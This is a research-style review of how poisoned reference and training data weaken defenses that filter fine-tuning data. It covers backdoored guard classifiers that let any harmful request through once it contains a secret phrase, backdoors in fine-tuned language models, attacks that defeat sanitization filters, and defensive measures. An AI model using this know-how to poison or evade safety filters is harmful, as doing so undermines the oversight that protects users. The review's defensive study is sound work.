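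Of the five, MW-Net is the most similar to SEAL, a defense for language models that also chooses weights so that a model trained on the weighted data does well on a trusted set. In the MW-Net test, 20% of the labels were wrong in both the trusted set and the training data, so a filter that only matched the mix of one to the mix of the other would have found no difference to correct. MW-Net still raised accuracy by about 12 points over no defense, probably because random errors partly cancel out. If an attacker had chosen the 20 wrong labels in the trusted set to reinforce each other, the loss in accuracy could have been larger.

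The same concern applies to the whole table. Zeng and colleagues wanted to know what happens when poison slips into the base set by mistake, so they used standard attacks and didn't search for the most damaging images. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Llama-3-8B through its fine-tuning data. When they changed only which examples they poisoned, and kept the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples the same, attack success ranged from 3% to 80%. They poisoned training data, not a reference set, but a test that draws its bad reference examples at random could also make a defense look much safer than it is.

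### The same filter with a clean and a dirty standard

A fairer way to measure the effect of a dirty reference is to change only the reference. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) came close to this with a filter that removes training examples too far from the average, or centroid, of their class. One version of the filter used the true centroids, and the other computed them from the poisoned data.

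The task was to tell handwritten ones from sevens. A simple classifier trained on clean data gets less than 1% of them wrong. The attacker could add poison equal to 30% of the clean data, or 23% of the total. Steinhardt and colleagues calculated that if the defense used the true centroids, no attack could push the error above about 7%, and the attacks they tried reached at most 4%. When the defense computed the centroids from the poisoned data, an attack raised the error to 40%.

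That difference is very large, but producing it took a lot of poison. When the attacker could add at most 5%, Steinhardt and colleagues could still guarantee a low error with the poisoned centroids. This fits the earlier example, in which averaging over all the anchors tolerated a large minority of planted ones.

Even a clean reference set doesn't guarantee safety. On a dataset of film reviews, adding 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% even though the filter used the true centroids. Reviews have very many features, many of them irrelevant to the task, so an attacker can do damage with points that stay close to the average.

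In a follow-up paper, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) attacked five filters that all learned what was normal from the poisoned data itself. Two measured an example's distance to the class centroids in different ways. The other three used, respectively, the distance to the example's nearest neighbors, its loss under a model trained on all the data, and how well it fit the main patterns in the data. Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class.

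By adding 3% poisoned data, Koh and colleagues raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%. They counted an attack as a success only if it worked against all five filters meant to remove poisoned data. None of the earlier attacks they tried did, so a developer who had tested the filters only against those attacks would have concluded that the filters worked.

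Only some of this damage came from corrupting the standard. The nearest-neighbor filter was easy to mislead because poisoned examples that lie close together count as each other's neighbors, so each looks normal. The filter used the five nearest neighbors, so a small group was enough. The attacks would have been just as effective without the filter.

The centroids, by contrast, barely moved. Koh and colleagues compared an attack planned around the clean centroids with one that kept adjusting as its own poison shifted them. On the spam data, the second attack raised the error by only a few more percentage points, so most of the damage came from poison that would also have passed a filter using the clean centroids. With ten times as much poison, the shift mattered much more. On the handwritten digits, the adjusting attack raised the error by 7.5 points, compared with 1.1 for the other.

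### Filters that learn from their reference

Many filters that prepare data for large models are themselves models trained on the reference set. This makes the set's influence harder to calculate than in a formula that averages distances.

In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when some of a filter's training data is poor. Their filters were versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches an image. They started with 10 million high-quality image-caption pairs and gradually replaced them with unfiltered pairs from Common Crawl. They trained a filter on each mixture, used it to select from 128 million other pairs, and trained a new model on the selection.

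The new models got worse as soon as the filter's training data contained even a small portion of unfiltered pairs, and the data the filter selected was then only slightly better than unfiltered data. In a related comparison, a filter trained on the high-quality source raised the new model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, from 17.6% to 28.9%. Contaminating the filter's training data would erase most of a gain that size.

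The filters' own ImageNet accuracy fell much more gradually, so a developer who checked a filter with an ordinary accuracy test could miss the problem. Fang and colleagues found the same mismatch among clean filters. One model performed about 30% worse on ImageNet than OpenAI's CLIP but filtered data just as well.

No attacker chose the unfiltered pairs, and many were presumably fine, so the experiment tests natural contamination. It measures the quality of the selected data, not its safety. A later result suggests that quality filters may matter less as training budgets grow. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained language models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Given enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any filtered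 version. A dirty quality filter would matter little for such a model, since it can be trained without one.

Mohri and colleagues also added junk text to the unfiltered sample. With enough training, large models did almost as well with added random strings as without them, and they benefited from most of the mixtures with shuffled-word documents. The researchers note, however, that someone could construct harmful data, such as false text that looks exactly like high-quality text. These reassuring results also don't extend to safety, because harmful fine-tuning examples, unlike junk, teach the model a clear and consistent behavior. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, 100 such examples were enough to remove most of a model's refusals.

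The best recent evidence on safety filters concerns guard models, which read requests to a language model and block the dangerous ones. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, studied the kind that Anthropic uses. A guard model learns from examples labeled harmful or harmless, so its training set plays much the same role as a pair of references. Bowers and colleagues added harmful requests that contained a secret phrase but were labeled "harmless", trying to make the guard let through any harmful request with that phrase.

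| Training examples | Poisoned examples | Poisoned share | Harmful requests with the phrase that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 | 32 | 0.4% | About 100% |
| About 16,500 | 32 | 0.2% | About 100% |
| About 33,000 | 32 | 0.1% | About 100% |

The share fell by a factor of four, but 32 poisoned examples worked every time. In a similar test with one of Anthropic's internal datasets, 67 of 100 harmful requests with the phrase got through with 32 examples, and all 100 did with 128. Bowers and colleagues ran that test only once for each amount.

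The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, just as about 250 documents can plant a hidden behavior in a language model. This is probably because the secret phrase appeared nowhere else in the training data, so the clean examples never contradicted the false rule, however many there were.

The backdoor affects only requests that contain the phrase, so it is a narrower failure than losing the whole filter. It is also harder to notice. Some poisoned guards became easier to fool with other disguised requests, which might have revealed the attack. But the poisoned versions of the internal guard did about as well as the clean one on ordinary attacks, and Bowers and colleagues conclude that a developer would plausibly have deployed them.

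### SOT with different references

*Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* comes closest to testing SOT with a bad reference. The researchers replaced the whole safe reference in one run and the whole harmful reference in another. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on SlimOrca, with random deletion for comparison. Another model rated helpfulness from 1 to 5.

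| Setup | Harmfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.426 | 3.764 |
| Random 80% of the data | 0.360 | 3.753 |
| SOT with its usual references | 0.197 | 3.895 |
| SOT with general safe examples from BeaverTails | 0.543 | 3.816 |
| SOT with a different harmful set | 0.194 | 3.836 |

SOT's harmfulness score of 0.543 suggests that its ranking was at least partly reversed, so that it discarded harmless examples and kept harmful ones. If the general safe examples had simply been useless, SOT would have discarded a roughly random fifth of the data, and harmfulness should have been near 0.360, the score for random deletion.

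The harmful reference stayed clean, but its push didn't prevent this. Both references came from BeaverTails in that run, so for a candidate resembling BeaverTails' risky questions, the harmful reference would have pushed it away while the other pulled it in. The pull seems to have been stronger, as the earlier calculations suggested it might be when planted anchors lie close to the harmful candidates.

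However, this is one result on one dataset, and the scores are noisy. On GSM8K, deleting a random fifth of the data raised harmfulness from 0.403 to 0.482, though there was no reason to expect an increase.

A developer who tested only the model's task performance would have had no reason to suspect the reference set, because helpfulness was slightly higher than with no defense.

The swap replaced all 50 safe examples with others that were also supposed to be safe, and nobody had chosen the new ones to resemble the harmful candidates, so it wasn't an attack. An attacker might control only one or six examples, and the test didn't measure partial replacement. The result shows how badly SOT can do when its safe reference comes from the wrong source, but it doesn't give a contamination rate at which SOT fails. A few well-chosen examples could do less damage than the full swap or, in principle,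 more.

The stable score with a different harmful set also doesn't show that the harmful reference can tolerate poison. The replacement set still contained genuinely harmful examples, which should push in roughly the same direction. SOT didn't depend much on the push in this test anyway, since the pull alone already reached 0.224. The test didn't cover a harmful reference full of ordinary task examples or refusals.

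The smallest reference set that works when clean is a poor guide to how many examples a developer needs for protection against poison. SOT's results leveled off somewhere between 10 and 50 safe examples, so verifying only ten would apparently hurt performance little if the set were clean. But each planted example would count for five times as much as in a set of 50. In the two-cluster example, two planted anchors out of ten would reverse the pull, compared with six out of 50.

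### Has anyone poisoned the references of a fine-tuning defense?

No published experiment seems to have planted examples in the safe or harmful reference set of SOT, or of any similar defense that compares fine-tuning data with both sets. SOT's own tests varied the source and size of the sets but not their purity.

Researchers in data valuation, a neighboring field that scores training examples by how much they help a model, usually corrupt the training data and keep the reference clean. *KAIROS* (2025) describes a typical setup, with 10,000 noisy training examples and 300 clean ones for validation. *LAVA*, the transport method of Just and colleagues, was about as good as KAIROS at finding poisoned fine-tuning data in these tests. *SAVA* also corrupts only the training set, using wrong labels, noisy images, backdoors and subtly altered images. These results show that transport methods can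 find poison when the reference is clean.

A transport-based ranking can come out backwards. *CAVA* (2026) covers training data in which each label names a class that the image does not belong to. When 5% of these labels were wrong, a transport score ranked the wrong labels above the valid ones on a dataset with ten classes, and did no better than chance on one with 20. The ranking reverses when the share of wrong labels crosses one divided by the number of classes, which is 10% for the first dataset and 5% for the second. The details differ from SOT's, but this is a real case of a ranking that depends on which side of a threshold the data falls.

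Noise in the reference can also weaken a valuation method without reversing its results. KNN-Shapley values training examples by how well they predict nearby validation examples. Adding noise to the validation set pushes all the values toward zero, which makes good and bad data harder to separate. For some methods, using a reference may not be worth the risk. Jahagirdar et al. (2024), in *Data Valuation in the Absence of a Reliable Validation Set*, compared several valuation methods with versions that need no validation set, and those versions generally did as well or better.

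Recent attacks on the curation of language-model data also leave the reference alone and poison the candidate data instead. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* tests filters that keep the examples with the highest quality scores. The filters removed many openly harmful examples, though in one case the harmful share of the remaining data rose because the filter removed harmless examples at a higher rate. But when the filter discarded 90% of the data, it kept more than 90% of the poisoned examples written to score well. If such examples made up 1% of a file, filtering would raise their share to about 9%. Models fine-tuned on the filtered data gave answers that averaged between 3.30 and 4.01 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5.

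A clean reference may not help against some of these attacks. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poison that survives several kinds of data filtering, even when the defender knows exactly what the attack is. One filter could even use a clean version of the poisoned dataset as its reference. To measure how much a dirty reference weakens a defense, an experiment therefore has to start with an attack that the defense stops when its reference is clean.

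None of these experiments involved deleting examples from a reference set. Fendley and colleagues found the same gap in research on poisoned training data. The experiments therefore don't measure how much worse SOT would perform if an attacker removed a topic from its harmful reference set.

A direct test of SOT would take fairly little compute. Researchers could replace between zero and ten of the 50 safe examples, run the weighting step, and count how many of the 500 harmful candidates end up among the 4,000 that SOT keeps. A filter that couldn't tell harmful examples from safe ones would keep about 400. The test needs no fine-tuning, and the weighting took about 11 minutes in SOT's own tests, so ten repetitions at each of the 11 levels would take roughly 20 hours. The replacements should include both random harmful examples and ones that closely resemble the harmful candidates, because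 results from Muhamed and colleagues suggest that their effects could differ widely. If real embeddings behave like the two tight clusters in the earlier example, the count should jump at around six planted examples. A gradual rise would mean that smoothing and the scatter of real texts matter more than they do in that example.

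## How can a defender keep or restore a trustworthy reference?

Reading every example isn't enough, because people miss some kinds of poison almost entirely. Automatic methods have recovered clean subsets from poisoned image datasets, but these methods depend on assumptions about how poison behaves. A defender can also limit the damage by using several independent sources and preventing later changes to the reference.

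### What inspectors miss

Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 annotators from three data-labeling companies to look for poison in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small photographs. For each of 16 attacks, three annotators checked a set of 1,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. Each annotator saw only one set. The last column of the table shows how much poison would remain if the defender kept only the images that passed.

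| What the attacker changed | Attacks | Poisoned images missed | Poison among images that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Image and label | 10 | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| Image only | 5 | Over 86% | About 9.5% |

The annotators also rejected 9.13% of the clean images, and the last column assumes the same rate for every attack. Flagging a random 10% of the images would miss 90% of the poison, so the annotators did little better than chance when only the image had changed.

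Even the better results don't guarantee a clean reference. If 1.3% of the images that passed are poisoned, a reference of 50 drawn from them has a 48% chance of containing at least one poisoned image. The frequency detector failed with one poisoned image in 100.

Adding inspectors helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three people check each image independently and the defender keeps it only if all three approve. About 0.13% of the poisoned images with changed labels would get through, but so would 64% of those with only their pixels changed, and the defender would also lose a quarter of the clean images. Real inspectors would probably do worse, because a change too subtle for one person is often too subtle for the others.

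An and colleagues found that guardrail models blocked far fewer harmful answers when these were embedded in benign samples, although an openly harmful answer should be easier to spot than a slightly altered photograph. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe poison that worked even after a model judge informed about the attack had filtered the data.

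### Sifting a clean subset out of a poisoned dataset

Drawing the safe reference at random from the customer's own file would be useless, because the reference would contain about the same share of harmful examples as the file. In the two-cluster example, SOT's pull toward the safe reference disappears when the two shares are equal. A reference selected from the file has to contain a much smaller share of harmful examples than a random draw would.

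Zeng and colleagues tried five existing automatic methods on images, and each did worse than random selection against at least one attack. Their own method, Meta-Sift, looks for the split of the data that makes one part hardest to predict from the other. If B is the part used for training, Meta-Sift looks for the B that maximizes

the total loss on the examples outside B, for a model trained only on B

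where B contains at least half the data. A model that has learned only from correctly labeled animals will have a high loss on a dog labeled "cat". If B contained many such images, the model would learn the error and the loss on the others would fall. The loss is therefore highest when B is clean and the poison is outside it.

Meta-Sift can't test every possible split because there are far too many, so it gives every image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. It repeats this with different random seeds, applies the results to randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of the images, and averages the weights. The images with the highest average weights in each class become the base set, and the whole process takes minutes.

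For each of 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 of the 50,000 images, none of them poisoned. Zeng and colleagues then gave these base sets to existing defenses. The table shows the results for the BadNets backdoor attack, in percent, with each defense tested on its usual dataset.

| Defense | Measure | Clean base set | Random draw from poisoned data | Meta-Sift's selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
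| Frequency detector | Poison caught | 89.3 | 44.9 | 88.5 |
| MNTD | AUC | 99.2 | 47.3 | 99.5 |
| Neural Cleanse | Attack success | 18.8 | 62.7 | 16.4 |
| I-BAU | Attack success | 12.6 | 96.6 | 10.7 |

The sifted sets worked about as well as clean ones. Larger selections are riskier, but on a dataset of traffic signs, precision stayed high up to about 2,000 images, or 5% of the data, for an attack that changed only the images. That may be enough for many defenses, which typically require a clean set of 5% of the training data, according to *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025).

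Meta-Sift assumes that poison is a minority of the data and comes from a different distribution. Zeng and colleagues tried to defeat it by disguising the poison in two ways, but its top 1,000 images were still clean. They leave open whether a stronger attack could succeed. If an attacker shifts every example slightly, there is no clean subset for the method to find.

A method that is good at picking clean images can still be bad at removing poisoned ones. Han and colleagues used Meta-Sift's ranking in reverse, discarding the 1,000 lowest-ranked images from a set of 50,000 that included 500 poisoned ones. Random removal would catch about ten poisoned images. Meta-Sift caught between 24 and 105 on average, depending on the attack, so most of the poison was in the middle of the ranking.

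Models tend to learn backdoor images quickly, so a newer method keeps the images about which the model stays uncertain during training (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026, *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*). Measuring uncertainty at a single point in training often left many poisoned images in the selection, but averaging it over many rounds left almost none, even though the selection kept 40% of the dataset.

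The method doesn't have to recover all the clean data. That would be difficult because, as *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) points out, some clean images have a loss as low as the poisoned ones, so no fixed cutoff separates them perfectly. Uncertainty could be a bad guide to ordinary labeling errors, however. A model often stays uncertain about a mislabeled image, so this method might keep exactly the images that Meta-Sift would reject.

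All of these tests used images. Meta-Sift's idea may also work for fine-tuning data, since a model trained on safe examples usually has a high loss on harmful answers. The Bayesian Data Scheduler already relies on this. There is less reason to expect a language model to be unusually confident about harmful answers.

### Keeping the poison as evidence

A defender who finds a poisoned example would normally delete it. Han and colleagues use it to find others. Their method, SAGE, starts with 22 images that an expert has checked, consisting of two clean images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and two confirmed poisons. It gives every other image i the score

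Σⱼ exp(a · sim(i, j)) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(a · sim(i, j))

Here sim(i, j) is the cosine similarity between image i and checked image j, and gⱼ is 1 if j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The constant a determines how much the most similar images dominate the score. It is a weighted vote, and SAGE removes any image that scores at least 0.5. Han and colleagues train the model that produces the embeddings on a different dataset, so they don't have to fit any parameters to just 22 examples.

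One test of SAGE used three attacks that have no trigger and aim to make the model misclassify one particular image. Each attack poisoned 500 of 50,000 images. SAGE found at least 480 of them on average and removed 1.5% to 2.0% of the data, and 35% to 51% of the removed images were clean. The attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time, compared with 15% to 100% without a defense.

SAGE performed worse on harder problems. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found 126 of 250 poisoned images, which still cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. Against four backdoor attacks, it reduced success rates from about 90% or more to between 13% and 46%.

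Finding even the small number of checked examples may take a lot of work. If 1% of the images are poisoned, an expert who never makes a mistake has to check about 200 to find two poisons. Inspectors who miss 86% of poisons would have to check about 1,400. SAGE is most useful when the defender already has a lead, for instance after an incident exposes some of the poisoned data.

SAGE also depends on the known poisons resembling the unknown ones. Han and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make the poisons more varied, though this might make each less effective. They don't test this, or what happens when the expert mistakes a poison for a clean image, but the formula gives a rough idea of the effect of such mistakes. Suppose a new poison is equally similar to all the checked poisons, and the other images have negligible weight. If two checked poisons are correctly labeled and one is mislabeled,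 the new poison scores 2/3 and SAGE removes it. If three are mislabeled instead of one, it scores 2/5 and stays. In this case, SAGE can therefore tolerate at most two errors among the 20 supposedly clean images, and fewer if the other images have some weight.

### Several sources instead of one

Suppose five unrelated organizations each supply ten safe examples and the developer pools them. An attacker who controls one organization then controls 20% of the reference. In the two-cluster example with 10% harmful candidate data, that is more than enough to reverse SOT's pull.

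The developer could instead score each candidate against the five references separately and take the median score. If at most two references are bad, the median lies between the lowest and highest scores from the good ones. This holds whether a bad reference is 10% or entirely poisoned, so the limit is now on the number of bad sources rather than bad examples.

An attacker who can get a few examples into every source is harder to stop. A reference of ten reverses when two of its examples are planted, so the attacker needs two in each of three references, or six in total, the same number as for a single reference of 50. With the median, the attacker has to reach three organizations but doesn't have to plant more examples.

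The developer can also combine the references themselves. A Wasserstein barycenter is the distribution with the smallest average squared transport distance to a group of distributions. One distant reference can drag it far away. Cardoso-Perelló and González-Sanz (2026), in *Huber-Wasserstein barycenters for robust distribution-valued data*, therefore change the cost of moving mass a distance d to

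½d² when d is below a cutoff c, and c·d − ½c² when it is above

Beyond the cutoff, the cost grows in proportion to distance. They prove that an attacker has to replace at least half of the distributions, or three out of five references, to move this barycenter arbitrarily far. But cosine distances are bounded, so nothing can move arbitrarily far in SOT, and the theorem alone doesn't rule out a harmful shift there.

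The gains in their experiments were sometimes small. In one, they estimated the typical daily pattern of passengers at London Underground stations that are busiest in the morning. They used data from 12 such stations and five that are busiest in the evening. The robust barycenter's average distance from other morning stations was 0.0518, compared with 0.0526 for the ordinary barycenter.

Grouping examples by source also helps against subtle attacks. Let β be the share of sources that are bad and k the number of examples from each source. If the good sources all draw from the same distribution, Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, show that the best possible error in estimating it is of the order of

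β / √k

*Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Chen, Li and Moitra, 2019) notes that when each source supplies only one example, an error of the order of β, the fraction of bad sources, is unavoidable. With 100 examples per source, the error is about a tenth as large, because a source can shift the estimate only a little without its examples standing out. Qiao and Valiant prove that their method achieves this when β is below 1/900, though they say this limit can be relaxed slightly. No method works once half the sources are bad, because the bad half could be as consistent as the good half, leaving no way to tell which is good.

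Honest sources also have to be similar to one another. Qiao and Valiant show that differences among these sources add an error that no method can remove. This could be a serious problem for safe references, since unpoisoned general safe examples from BeaverTails made SOT perform worse than no defense.

The sources must also be independent. Two public safety datasets that reuse Anthropic's data may share its errors, so a developer should count the shared part as one source.

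### Locking the reference and recording where it came from

Someone could alter a clean reference set after the developer assembles it. The developer can detect this by storing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and checking the file against it before each run. The check reveals edits, replacements and deletions. Deletions are especially hard to find by inspection, because every remaining example may be fine. The developer has to store the hash where people who can edit the file can't change it, or an attacker could replace both.

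Locking the reference file doesn't remove poison that is already there, but it stops an attacker from removing clean examples afterwards. If the attacker can only add examples before the developer locks the file, the contamination limit beyond which no defense can work rises. For example, it rises from 5% to 9.1% when the total variation distance between the safe and harmful sources is 0.1.

A provenance record lists who wrote each example, who labeled it and which dataset it came from. Developers need this information to know how many independent sources they have. It also lets them remove everything from a source that turns out to be bad, including poison that nobody has recognized. For web data, the record should include the content or its hash as well as the address, because anyone who buys an expired domain, like those in LAION-400M, can change the content at that address.

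A record shows where an example came from, but not whether its author was honest. A locked reference also becomes outdated as customers bring new kinds of legitimate tasks. Updating it automatically from data the filter has accepted would allow the gradual attack Kloft and Laskov describe, so each new version needs the same checks as the original.

The case for these controls comes mainly from how the attacks work, since the experiments on dirty base sets did not test them.

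### Contaminating one's own reference on purpose

A developer can find out how much poison a defense tolerates by planting different amounts in a copy of the reference. The developer should then publish a curve showing the defense's performance as the poison rate rises from zero to the point where the defense does no better than deleting data at random, rather than a single rate for each defense, as Zeng and colleagues did.

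How much poison a ranking survives depends on the rest of the setup. In the two-cluster example, SOT's ranking survives 12 planted examples when 25% of the candidate data is harmful, but three reverse it when the harmful share is 5%. Publishing only the curve for 25% would be very misleading, so the tests should also cover low harmful shares, poison selected to do the most damage, deletion, and the harmful reference.

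Such a curve can only overstate a defense's tolerance. If six planted examples break the defense, it tolerates at most five, but a more skillful attacker might need only two. Koh and colleagues found that filters that withstood earlier attacks failed against attacks designed to evade them.

Attackers can learn from the published curve how many examples to aim for, but anyone with a copy of the defense could measure that themselves. Developers who rely on the defense need the number to decide how carefully to check their references.

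### How large should the reference be?

A larger reference dilutes each planted example. In the two-cluster example with 10% harmful candidate data, an attacker who can edit the file has to plant 51 examples in a reference of 500, but only six in a reference of 50. The work of checking the reference grows in proportion to its size, as Han and colleagues note.

Whether a larger reference set helps against a poisoned source depends on how much of the source is poisoned. The table shows the chance that an unchecked random sample contains enough poison to reverse SOT's pull in the same example.

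| Reference size | 5% of the source poisoned | 12% of the source poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6% | 34% |
| 50 | 3.8% | 56% |
| 500 | Under 0.001% | 91% |

The reversal happens when more than 10% of the reference is poisoned. Drawing a larger reference brings its contamination rate closer to the source's, so the defense becomes safer if less than 10% of the source is poisoned and more likely to fail if more than 10% is.

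Inspecting examples can bring a bad source below the threshold, but only if inspectors can see the poison. With the error rates for images whose labels had also changed, inspection would reduce the poisoned share from 12% to 1.6%, and the developer would have to inspect about 62 examples to keep 50. With the error rate for changes to the image alone, 11.4% of the accepted examples would still be poisoned, and a larger reference would still make failure more likely.

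For the harmful reference, with its 5,000 examples, a developer might check only a random sample. Suppose a stress test shows that the defense works as long as less than 2% of the reference is poisoned. If m is the share of poisoned examples that inspectors miss, the number they must check without finding any poison, for 95% confidence, is about

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.02 × (1 − m))

That is 149 examples if inspectors never miss, 167 if they miss 10.8% and about 1,070 if they miss 86%. The calculation assumes an expert reviews anything the inspectors flag and clears the false alarms.

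Which examples a defender checks may matter more than how many. When Han and colleagues balanced the clean images across classes, SAGE needed two confirmed poisons and wrongly removed about 200 clean images. With randomly chosen clean images, it needed about five confirmed poisons and wrongly removed between 1,500 and 2,200. The equivalent for a safe reference of 50 texts would be to cover each kind of legitimate request in the task.

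Diluting poison with clean examples doesn't work against every attack. Draganov and colleagues found that the effect of their poison depended on its percentage of the training data, so dilution should weaken it, but the same isn't true of the guard-model backdoor that Bowers and colleagues studied. A larger reference also doesn't protect a nearest-neighbor filter, because a single planted example can still defeat it.
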